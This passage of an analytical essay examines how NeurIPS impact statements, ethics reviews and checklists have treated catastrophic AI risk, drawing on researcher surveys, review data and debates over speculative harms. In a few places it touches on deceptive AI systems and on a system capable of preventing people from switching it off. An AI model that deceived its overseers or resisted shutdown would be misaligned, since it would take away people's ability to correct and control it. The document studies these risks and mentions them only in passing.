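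If employers discouraged frank statements, company papers might differ from university papers. Ashurst and colleagues classed 1,163 papers (61%) as purely academic, 122 (6%) as purely industrial and 613 (32%) as mixed. The opt-out rate was 11% for academic papers, 7% for industrial papers and 9% for mixed papers.

Company authors opted out least, but this is only weak evidence against the incentive account because the difference could be due to chance. If they had opted out at the academic rate, about 13 of their 122 papers would have contained no real statement. The actual number was eight, and a result that low or lower would occur by chance about one time in 14.

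Subject matter could also explain the difference. Theorists opted out most often, so a company that publishes little theory will have a low opt-out rate whatever it tells its staff. Ashurst and colleagues did not break the rates down by subject and employer together, though anyone could do so with their dataset.

A larger problem is that an opt-out doesn't show which harms an author considered mentioning. A nervous employer might prefer a bland paragraph on efficiency and fairness to "Not applicable", which looks careless under a famous company's name. Pressure from employers could therefore lower the opt-out rate while making the statements less frank. Length is an equally poor measure of frankness. Ashurst and colleagues note that if company policy does help explain the longer US statements, the effort could be sincere or could be "ethics washing", a show of concern that changes nothing.

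The academic authors were also an imperfect comparison group. Ashurst and colleagues think industry incentives probably affected many of them, partly because so many papers were collaborations. A doctoral student who hopes to work at Google has some of the same reasons for caution as someone who already works there. A better test would compare the harms that company and university authors named in papers on the same subject.

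### What researchers answered in confidence

Surveys come closer to showing what researchers privately believed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published the previous year at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Answers were confidential, and the invitation did not mention the survey's subject. Respondents were asked to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide their probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

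The question is conditional on such machines existing, so someone who answers 5% but doubts that anyone will ever build them would put the overall chance of disaster below 5%.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked about the same five outcomes, surveying researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and people who had answered in 2016. Most replied in autumn 2019, but a technical error had removed some questions, so others replied in March 2020, just after NeurIPS announced its new requirement. Of the surveys covered here, this one was closest in time to the 2020 statements, and its respondents were the closest match to the people who wrote them.

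Two years after the statements, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. It asked them whether decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". This wording covers catastrophes short of human extinction as well, since a nuclear war need not kill everyone.

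*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) repeated the 2016 question in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues, including NeurIPS. The newest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), questioned AI preprint authors in summer 2024 and included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

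| Survey | Year of answers | Respondents | Response rate | Weight given to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | 21% | At least half gave "extremely bad" outcomes 5% or more |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019–20 | 373 on this question | About 20% | At least half gave them 2% or more |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | 327 | About 5% of the target group | 36% found a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible |
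| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes 10% or more |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 4,260 | 4–8% | 3% named existential risk as their main worry |

In 2019 the median respondent thought "extremely good" outcomes much more likely than "extremely bad" ones, giving them chances of 20% and 2%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, reports that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance.

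Disbelief in catastrophic risk can therefore explain only some of the 2020 statements that left it out. It may explain a large share of them, because half of the 2019 respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of 2% or less, and some of them presumably answered zero. Someone who sees a 1% chance of catastrophe decades from now could reasonably say they don't expect one.

### How far to trust the surveys

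Most of the people invited to the 2019 survey did not answer, and they may have been less worried than those who did. Zhang and colleagues invited about 3,000 people, and at least 187 gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 2% or more. Even if everyone who did not answer would have said zero, that gives a rough lower bound of 6% of those invited, compared with the roughly 3% of statements that may mention catastrophe. The true share was almost certainly much higher, because the people who did not answer are unlikely to have all said zero.

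Katja Grace, who led the 2016 and 2023 surveys, defends their methods in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group that runs the series. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Grace also examined respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so the headline figure can't have come from a high response rate among worried enthusiasts.

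That result also suggests that some of the answers were shallow. People who can't remember thinking about a subject will still enter a number if a survey requires one, and 5% is a convenient way to say "unlikely". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Unfamiliarity may cause the lack of concern, or people who are already worried may read more about safety. Either way, some researchers may have doubted the risk without giving the arguments much thought.

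The answers also depended on how the question was worded. One version in 2023 asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Across the different wordings, 38% to 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

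In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complains that the survey's framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that the group behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

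Their own survey has a weaker sample by some measures. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, a rate of 4.3%. They are also openly sceptical of the attention given to existential risk, so neither team is neutral. The two teams' results are still compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

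### From belief to statement

The 2019 answers suggest that most teams at the 2020 conference included somebody who gave catastrophe at least a small chance. If half of all researchers put it at 2% or more, and a paper has three authors with independent views, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-0.5^3 = 0.875.$$

Co-authors often think alike, so the real figure is probably lower, but it would still be far above the share of statements that mention catastrophe.

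The gap shows that authors expressed their beliefs selectively, which is normal and not necessarily dishonest. An author who worries about climate change doesn't mention it in every paper. But the gap doesn't show why authors were selective. Three researchers could all put the chance of extinction at 5% in a survey and leave it out of their impact statements for different reasons. One thinks the risk has nothing to do with a new clustering algorithm, another fears that a reviewer would laugh, and the third has never thought about extinction while writing a paper and produces a number only when asked.

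The 2016 survey offers some direct support for the irrelevance explanation. Grace and colleagues showed respondents an argument by Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might pose a risk, and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Seventy per cent called the problem at least moderately important, while 11% said it was not a real problem. But 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them considered the problem at least moderately important but less valuable to work on at the time than other problems.

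A researcher who thought the problem was real, but was for other people or a later decade to deal with, could honestly write a statement that didn't mention catastrophe. Long timelines probably contributed to this view. In 2019, researchers' combined forecast put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060 at only 50%. Yet 48% of the 2016 respondents wanted society to prioritize research on reducing AI's risks more than it did, so many did think somebody should be working on the problem.

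The open question from 2024 is useful because respondents had little reason to fear for their reputations and had not been prompted with the word "extinction". Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Another 4% named alignment and control, and some of those answers may also have concerned catastrophe.

If fear of colleagues had been the main reason for silence in 2020, a private question should have drawn mentions from many more than 3% of respondents. The result suggests that many researchers who assign catastrophe some probability don't think of it first. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents could name only one concern, whereas a NeurIPS statement had room for several. The 3% therefore leaves out anyone whose second-greatest worry was extinction.

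The same survey suggests that statements are also a poor guide to researchers' worries about ordinary harms. In the 2020 sample of statements, bias came up almost four times as often as labour. In 2024, 7.1% of the researchers surveyed named the impact on jobs as their main worry, and only 4.5% named bias. The two groups of researchers were different, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 may have changed people's minds. Still, the comparison suggests that authors left out some respectable worries as well, which weakens the case for a special taboo on catastrophe.

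To identify the authors who kept quiet, someone would have had to ask authors in confidence, soon after the deadline, whether they thought their paper was relevant to a catastrophic risk, and then compare each answer with the published statement. An author who said yes but didn't mention the risk in the statement would fit the third explanation. Asking now would be less reliable, because after six years people may misremember their reasons.

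### Testimony about reputation

Individual accounts could fill part of this gap, but few exist, and nobody seems to have published a first-hand account of removing a mention of catastrophic risk from a 2020 statement.

The most direct testimony comes from Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who co-wrote a 2021 paper on unsolved safety problems. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, he explains that he and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks) "to prevent alienating readers". He thought research that concerned only AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics and many industry researchers.

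They treated existential risk in a similar way. To avoid "needless dismissiveness", they left it implicit, hinted at it or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead. Hendrycks would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection (spotting inputs or behaviour unlike anything previously seen) could reduce existential risks from engineered microorganisms and deceptive AI systems, but the paper did not include that discussion.

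These researchers clearly believed in the risk, thought it relevant to their paper and deliberately toned down their discussion of it, but the paper was a research agenda, not an impact statement. Hendrycks says the motive was recruitment. The aim was to have more than a third of machine learning researchers working on safety, and he expected interesting problems to attract them better than philosophical arguments would. He doesn't describe losing a job or a publication. His account supports the view that many readers were dismissive. He had thought hard about how to persuade them, but this is still one person's judgement of his audience.

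Other remarks offer weaker evidence of the same thing. The LessWrong commenter who hoped in 2020 that the new rule would make safety work more acceptable evidently thought it was not yet fully accepted. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. A concerned author who shared that assumption would have expected to be alone in worrying about it. Grace has a stake in this claim, since correcting the assumption is one of the reasons given for running the surveys.

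Michael and colleagues tried to measure what NLP researchers assumed about their peers' views by surveying them and asking them to predict one another's answers. They feared that early-career researchers might avoid a topic they thought important because they believed the community did not value it. Some predictions were badly wrong. For instance, 67% of respondents agreed that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents had predicted. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be less likely to voice such views in public.

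On AGI, though, the respondents predicted their colleagues' views fairly accurately. In the survey, 58% agreed that understanding its possible development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents correctly expected opinion to be divided. So by 2022 a worried NLP researcher had no reason to feel alone in thinking AGI important. Researchers may have felt differently two years earlier, before GPT-3 and its successors revived the discussion.

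By May 2023, many prominent researchers had signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Their signatures show that the subject had become easier to raise, at least for people with secure reputations, but they don't show how much a doctoral student would have risked by raising it in June 2020.

There also seems to be no published account by a machine learning researcher who denies that discussing existential risk around 2020 hurt researchers professionally. This is only weak evidence that it did, because a researcher who felt no pressure would have had little reason to write about it.

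## What ethics reviewers raised, and the dispute over which harms belong

Ethics reviewers also influenced which harms authors wrote about. Authors whose papers went through ethics review learned what the reviewers objected to, and from 2021 anyone could read some of the reviews online. The public reviews deal mostly with bias, data and privacy. Researchers still disagree about whether an impact statement should also cover harms that would be far larger but have never happened.

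### Thirteen papers in 2020

In 2020 the programme chairs recruited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness. Ordinary reviewers could flag any paper, but only the 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to the ethics reviewers. According to the chairs' account, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow quotes in a blog post, *The Ethics Board* (2021), NeurIPS rejected four of these papers because of ethical considerations and accepted seven on conditions. It presumably accepted the other two unconditionally.

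Some of the seven teams had to discuss risks more clearly in their broader impact sections, and others had to change the submission itself, for example by removing a problematic dataset. The chairs did not explain what was wrong with the four rejected papers, so outsiders can't tell whether any posed a danger to large numbers of people. Fortnow couldn't tell which criteria the chairs had used, and warned against rejecting papers "because you don't like the outcome or the questions they ask".

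The 2020 call for papers allowed NeurIPS to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds, and the chairs' figures suggest that it did. Liu and colleagues, who studied the 2021 reviews, write that such rejections were not possible until that year. Ethics reviewers saw only about one submission in 700 in 2020, all with strong technical reviews, but NeurIPS rejected almost a third of them. Hullman argued that authors were slightly safer not mentioning dangers reviewers might miss, and this rejection rate makes her argument more plausible.

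### The categories on the 2021 form

In 2021 NeurIPS sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers regardless of their chance of acceptance, because the chairs wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive". Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. These reviewers could choose from seven areas of concern, and the chairs recruited 105 ethics reviewers to cover those areas.

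| Area of concern | Ethics reviewers with this expertise | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 47 | 52 |
| Privacy and security | 34 | 51 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 24 | 47 |
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 92 | 34 |
| Responsible research practice | 45 | 30 |
| Legal compliance | 13 | 28 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 43 | 22 |

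The chairs based this list on common issues from 2020 and on their own expectations, so a concern raised often in the first year was more likely to get its own category in the second than one nobody had raised. Reviewers worried about weapons or loss of control could still have chosen "inappropriate applications and impact", where the example on the form was human rights. Reviewers flagged this area most often, but the chairs did not report how many of the 52 papers involved large-scale harm. The chairs had almost twice as many experts on bias as on applications, although reviewers flagged fewer papers for bias.

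Bengio and colleagues list facial recognition among the most common issues, along with text and image generators that could produce material for misinformation campaigns, and researchers publishing attacks on publicly deployed systems without properly warning the organisation concerned. The generators and the published attacks could lead to misuse at scale. Weapons and mass casualties aren't on the list, but a list of common issues would omit anything that came up only once or twice.

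Whether a paper got an ethics review at all was partly luck. As an experiment, NeurIPS had two separate committees review each of 882 submissions. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If they had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been

$$\frac{23 \times 22}{882} \approx 0.6,$$

so they did better than chance, but not by much. The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Among the papers that two of them assessed, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they split in about 26%.

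The chairs also searched submissions by keyword for papers that reviewers should have flagged. They looked for datasets withdrawn by their creators, and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar search the next year, with terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition". These searches are an easy way to catch known problems. Neither account mentions a search for "pathogen" or "nerve agent", which would have been just as easy.

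The emphasis on education may have favoured harms that authors could fix before publication. In 2021 the chairs of NAACL, a language technology conference, accepted seven papers conditionally. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), most of the conditions concerned research on people, review boards and the terms of service of websites that supplied data. At NeurIPS, all eight conditionally accepted papers eventually got in. The chairs rejected one paper in the main track on ethical grounds because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes in time. An ethics reviewer can ask a team to replace a dataset within a few weeks, but can make no comparable request of a team whose method might, together with hundreds of others, lead to an AI system that nobody can control.

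### Ninety-six public reviews

Liu and colleagues coded 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers, all that were publicly available. In 21 reviews (21.9%), reviewers raised a policy matter, such as missing approval for an animal experiment or a missing discussion of negative impacts. In 67 (69.8%), they raised another kind of issue, chiefly bias, questionable datasets, privacy, surveillance or the environmental cost of large models.

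Some of these reviewers speculated about possible harms. One wrote that voice conversion software might help white supremacists harass people. Another thought that a method for identifying individuals from a few of their decisions would interest marketers and the police. Neither cited a case of this happening. Like the authors, ethics reviewers did not seem to need proof of a harm if it was a familiar kind.

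Liu and colleagues don't report how often each issue came up, and catastrophic harm is not among the themes they describe. Their sample of 50 papers includes every accepted paper with an ethics review, plus a few rejected ones whose authors chose to make their reviews public. It omits 215 rejected papers, about four-fifths of those flagged, because NeurIPS did not publish their ethics reviews.

The unpublished reviews probably differ from the public ones. Authors answered 56 of the 96 public reviews, or 58%, but Bengio and colleagues report responses to only 31% of all ethics reviews, so the rate for unpublished reviews must have been about a quarter. Authors who expected a rejection may have had little reason to reply. Authors also withdrew 29% of flagged submissions, compared with 20% of submissions overall. A warning about a dangerous paper could well be among the unpublished reviews.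 But the chairs rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds, so most of the 215 must have failed for other reasons.

In all 56 responses to the public ethics reviews, authors were open to at least some of the reviewer's suggestions. Two-thirds of the reviews asked authors to add material, and only six asked them to remove any. Ethics reviewers could therefore have got discussions of catastrophic risk into published papers by asking for them.

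### Problems shared by a whole subfield

In 14 of the 96 reviews (14.6%), the ethics reviewer described the problem as affecting the paper's subfield or the whole field. One reviewer wrote that the ethical issues in an image generation paper came entirely from its general topic, not its new algorithm, but that the paper "inherits the ethical issues of the broader problem" by advancing the subfield.

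Some reviewers treated this as a reason not to hold the problem against the authors. One conceded that people could misuse a kind of image generator, but wrote that the risk "doesn't seem particularly unique" to it and should not prevent acceptance. Another defended a team that had used two contested image collections, arguing that the collections were fairly well established and that one team should not have to answer for them.

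One reviewer looked at a paper on federated learning, which trains a model without pooling everyone's data in one place. The reviewer thought the ethical issues came from the technique, not the paper, but still wanted the team to explain how known criticisms of the technique applied to its health data. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the 14 reviewers excused the paper, but the share of reviews that did was at most about one in seven.

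It is fair not to reject a paper over a risk that its whole subfield shares. Rejecting one paper for a risk that 200 others share would be arbitrary and would barely reduce the risk. But that is a poor reason not to mention the risk, because nobody reviews the subfield as a whole, and catastrophic risks from machine learning are nearly always shared in this way. Liu and colleagues recommend that authors state whether each harm is specific to their paper or common to the subfield, and begin with the specific ones. They suspect that authors avoid discussing shared problems because they fear repetition or undue blame.

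### The case for documented harms

Few people have argued specifically about catastrophic risk in impact statements, so most of the relevant arguments come from wider debates about AI risk and regulation. The early discussion at NeurIPS was mainly about people whom AI already harms. Ashurst and colleagues' December 2020 workshop presented the new rules as part of a "larger reckoning with the role of AI in perpetuating injustice" and spoke of protecting populations at risk. Its panel on harms included Sherry Stanley from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Deborah Raji, who chaired the panel, later helped run the ethics reviews of 2021 and 2022.

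*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from people who think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from such harms. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who spoke on another panel at the 2020 workshop, regards such talk as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and loss of privacy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

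*AI Snake Oil*, by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AGI meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". This objection is serious for impact statements. Other researchers can test a claim that a face recognition model may work badly for some groups, and the author can correct the model, but nobody can check a claim that a paper might contribute to human extinction or say what its author should do about it. Prunkl and colleagues also listed "overly speculative" statements among the ways the requirement could go wrong.

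In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Hullman (2024) suggests that authors discuss impacts alongside related work, cite existing critical research, and add their own views only where that research leaves gaps. This would suit authors who know how to review literature but have no training in social forecasting. It would not exclude catastrophic risk, since books and reports about it already existed in 2020. But a commenter on Hullman's post objected that authors would copy the same few references from one another, and that novel research may have no critical literature to cite. In that case, new dangers would be the hardest to mention.

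The claim that talk of catastrophe displaces other concerns has weaker support. Swoboda and colleagues, who include Carina Prunkl, break the argument into steps, one of which is that discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distracts from present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More money could also pay for work on both present harms and existential risk.

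NeurIPS statements had no length limit, so discussing catastrophe could displace discussion of other harms only by taking up authors' limited attention. Most authors in the one survey on the subject spent less than two hours on their statement, and some might have spent that time on extinction and forgotten about privacy. Researchers could look for signs of this in the public dataset by checking whether statements that mention catastrophic harm mention bias less often than other statements on the same subject.

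### The case for severe harms without precedent

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before acting leads people to systematically neglect certain risks. One of their examples is the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before it exploded in 1986.

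The point can be put in numbers. If a certain type of disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90.$$

People should therefore expect a decade without accidents even if the danger is real. For most technologies this is tolerable, because engineers learn from the first accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that this kind of learning fails if the first accident is irreversible or affects the whole world.

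Casper and colleagues write about laws, as do most of the people they criticise. They quote an article in favour of a high standard of evidence when "policymakers pursue highly committal policy". A sentence in an impact statement doesn't ban anything, so it is not highly committal. Someone could therefore oppose a law based on unproven risks and still, without contradiction, want researchers to write about those risks. Much of the disagreement about evidence therefore doesn't apply to impact statements.

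A strict standard of evidence can also work against the people Gebru and Kaltheuner want to protect. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, as saying there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". They add that existing evidence covers obvious bias in language models better than subtle bias, and Western concerns better than problems such as caste in India. An author who mentioned only well-documented harms might leave out subtle bias and non-Western problems too.

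Severity alone isn't enough to decide which harms belong in a statement, though, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe that begins with almost any paper. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that questions leading arguments for existential risk from AI, notes that doubts about how likely such threats are make work on problems like poverty and climate change relatively more attractive. Probability therefore matters, even if nobody can estimate it exactly. An author who wants to raise a severe harm can at least explain how the method would contribute to it, since a warning without that explanation would apply equally well to every other paper.

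Some researchers and policy writers reject the choice between present and future harms. The short paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, discusses large-scale social harms, malicious use and an irreversible loss of control together. Stuart Russell, another organiser of the 2020 workshop, is a co-author. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a middle position on evidence, counting simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as well as harms already observed. A NeurIPS author could meet this standard before a disaster happens, for example by citing an experiment in which a similar system did something dangerous.

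Views also vary within the two camps. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Five of the speakers considered other catastrophic threats, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, more credible than existential risk from AI. Someone with this view could think that rogue AI doesn't belong in an impact statement but still want a protein design team to mention pathogens.

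### What companies now prepare for

Later events partly test both positions. In 2021, NeurIPS researchers working on molecules warned that their work could help someone develop chemical agents, though they had no attack to cite. The next year, as Swoboda and colleagues recount, other researchers showed how easily people could repurpose an AI system for designing medicines. It generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than known chemical weapons. A rule limiting statements to documented harms would have excluded the 2021 warning, which proved well founded within a year. Still, the later researchers demonstrated a capability rather than an attack, so someone who counts only actual victims could say that nothing has changed.

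AI companies now plan for such harms. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems. The frameworks mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for AI developers and a California law both require these frameworks.

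Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody had identified before, because they concentrated on categories they had defined in advance. NeurIPS had the same problem with its flag list. The companies' categories cover much more severe harms, but a harm outside them could still go unnoticed.

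The frameworks are limited evidence that the risks are real. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, argues that companies talk about existential risk to look responsible and to deflect attention from the harm they do now. The vague commitments that Stelling and colleagues found would be consistent with either this explanation or a sincere effort at an early stage.

Holding back a product is stronger evidence of concern than publishing a policy. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave them access so they could secure their software. That June it released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards.

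These events make it harder to argue that weapons and cyberattacks were too far-fetched to mention in 2020. But Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that harms can seem predictable in hindsight even when they were hard to foresee. Dangers that later became prominent are also easier to remember than warnings that came to nothing, and nobody has counted those warnings.

It is easier to foresee that AI systems will one day be good at hacking than to know which papers will contribute to that ability. It came from years of work by many teams on network designs, training methods and hardware. Someone who invented a slightly better optimiser in 2020 could have predicted the ability without knowing whether the optimiser would contribute to it. Whether the inventor should have mentioned hacking depends on how directly the optimiser contributed to that ability, what the inventor knew at the time, and whether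 a warning would have helped anyone prepare.

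## How the checklist has treated catastrophic harm since 2021

NeurIPS required a separate broader impact section for only one year. The new programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained the change in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. They praised the 2020 statements, but had concluded from a survey of authors, the December workshop and conversations with researchers that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it.

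The chairs replaced the broader impact section with a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. Authors answered each question with yes, no or "n/a" (not applicable) and could add a short justification. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the question on impact was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" It left out benefits, which had taken up much of the 2020 statements. Authors could answer no without risking rejection for that answer.

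The chairs also put the questions into the paper template so that authors would think about these matters earlier. This is a small improvement at best, because most researchers open the template after they have results to write up.

### A third of papers

Impact statements did not count towards the page limit in 2020, but from 2021 any discussion of impact in the main text did. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts in the extra space, but authors could use it for another experiment instead, which reviewers would probably value more.

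Liu and colleagues found discussions of impact in 768 of the 2021 papers, or 32.9%. In 2020, 1,713 papers had contained more than an opt-out, so the number fell by more than half even though the conference had grown. Discussions in the main text were also shorter, with a median of 113 words compared with 138 for the 2020 statements. About 29% of the 768 papers had a discussion in the appendix, which has no length limit but which reviewers don't have to read.

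The search could have missed authors who discussed impact without using a phrase such as "societal impact". Liu and colleagues checked a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no such discussion. A dozen is a small sample. If a fifth of those papers had contained one, the chance of missing them all would still have been

$$0.8^{12} \approx 0.07.$$

But even then, fewer than half of all papers would have discussed their impact.

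Fewer papers discussed impact in 2021, so fewer were likely to mention catastrophic risk. If 1% of discussions mentioned it, that would be about 17 papers in 2020 and eight in 2021. The actual number may have fallen less, since authors worried about catastrophe were perhaps the least likely to stop writing about impact. The team that warned about biological weapons in 2021 was not required to do so.

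### What authors answer now

The current checklist has 16 questions, three of which relate to severe harm. In the paper template, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to justify every answer, even "n/a", in one or two sentences. The conference rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them. It publishes the answers with accepted papers, whereas publishing them was optional in 2021.

In question 9, authors state whether their research conforms "in every respect" to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. An answer of "n/a" means they have not read the Code.

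Question 10 is about broader impacts, and covers benefits again as well as harms. NeurIPS lists these examples of negative impacts:

- malicious or unintended uses, such as disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance
- unfair decisions about specific groups
- privacy
- security

Here, "n/a" means that the work has no societal impact. This is a stronger claim than the 2020 opt-out sentence, which ruled out only foreseeable consequences. Few researchers who develop general methods could be sure of it, though the template's general instructions also allow "n/a" when a question doesn't apply.

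NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research, and asks authors to report a harmful application only if there is a "direct path" to it. For example, someone who improves image generators might mention deepfakes, but someone who invents a generic algorithm for training neural networks does not need to mention that it could help people build deepfake generators faster.

This pair of examples probably matters more for catastrophic risk than the list of harms does. Exempting generic methods is reasonable for deepfakes, because readers would learn nothing from thousands of papers repeating that better training methods also help people make deepfakes. But many arguments for catastrophic risk concern this kind of general progress, to which each paper adds a little. NeurIPS doesn't say whether authors should consider less direct paths to harm when the possible harm is much larger. An author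 who applies the deepfake example to weapons or loss of control will conclude that a generic method needs no warning about those either.

Question 11 is about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet. NeurIPS suggests usage rules, restricted access and safety filters. This is the most practical of the three questions because authors report what they did about a danger. But it covers only the release of data and models, so a team that publishes only a dangerous method can answer "n/a", even though NeurIPS expects papers to contain enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

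A "yes" to question 10 also means only that the authors discussed some positive and negative impacts, so a team can truthfully give that answer if it mentions disinformation but leaves out weapons.

### Weapons, mass casualties and loss of control

NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023. In the safety section, NeurIPS asks researchers to consider whether people could use their technology to "harm, injure or kill people", including through side effects and misuse. It refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". NeurIPS (2026) reprints the Code in its handbook with both passages unchanged.

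The Code covers weapons but doesn't mention mass casualties or loss of control. Its safety clause applies equally to a technology that might kill one person and one that might kill a million. Other clauses come closer to large-scale harm by mentioning "serious accidents" and the impersonation of public figures to influence politics.

The ban on weapons research, like the similar rule in the 2020 call, depends on a project's main purpose, so it wouldn't cover drug-design software that can also design nerve agents. NeurIPS evidently knows about that danger, because the Code's reading list includes the paper that demonstrated it. A researcher who built such software would have to consider the danger under the safety clause, but the question about the Code requires only a "yes" and a sentence or two.

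| Document | Weapons | Mass casualties | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | No | No | No |
| NeurIPS Code of Ethics | Yes | No | No |
| NeurIPS reviewer guidelines, 2023 | Yes, including biochemical | No | Only switching off faulty systems |
| NeurIPS ethics reviewer guidelines, 2024 | Yes, autonomous | No | No |

NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*, which are also meant for authors, go furthest. They include the question of whether anyone could build a method into a weapons system, and note that drug discovery methods can also help design biochemical weapons. They also recommend being able to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. This is close to addressing loss of control, but it doesn't cover a system capable enough to prevent people from switching it off.

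In the same guidelines, NeurIPS acknowledges that real-world impact "often emerges from the cumulative progress of many papers". But it concludes only that the impact is hard to attribute to an individual paper, and doesn't suggest who should assess that impact as a whole.

NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) lists the misuse of autonomous weapons, alongside misinformation and deepfakes, as an example of a safety concern. None of these references to weapons is in the checklist that authors fill in. Similarly, in 2020 the organisers' blog post mentioned "nefarious uses" but the template did not. Large AI developers' safety frameworks, by contrast, mainly cover cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons capable of mass killing.

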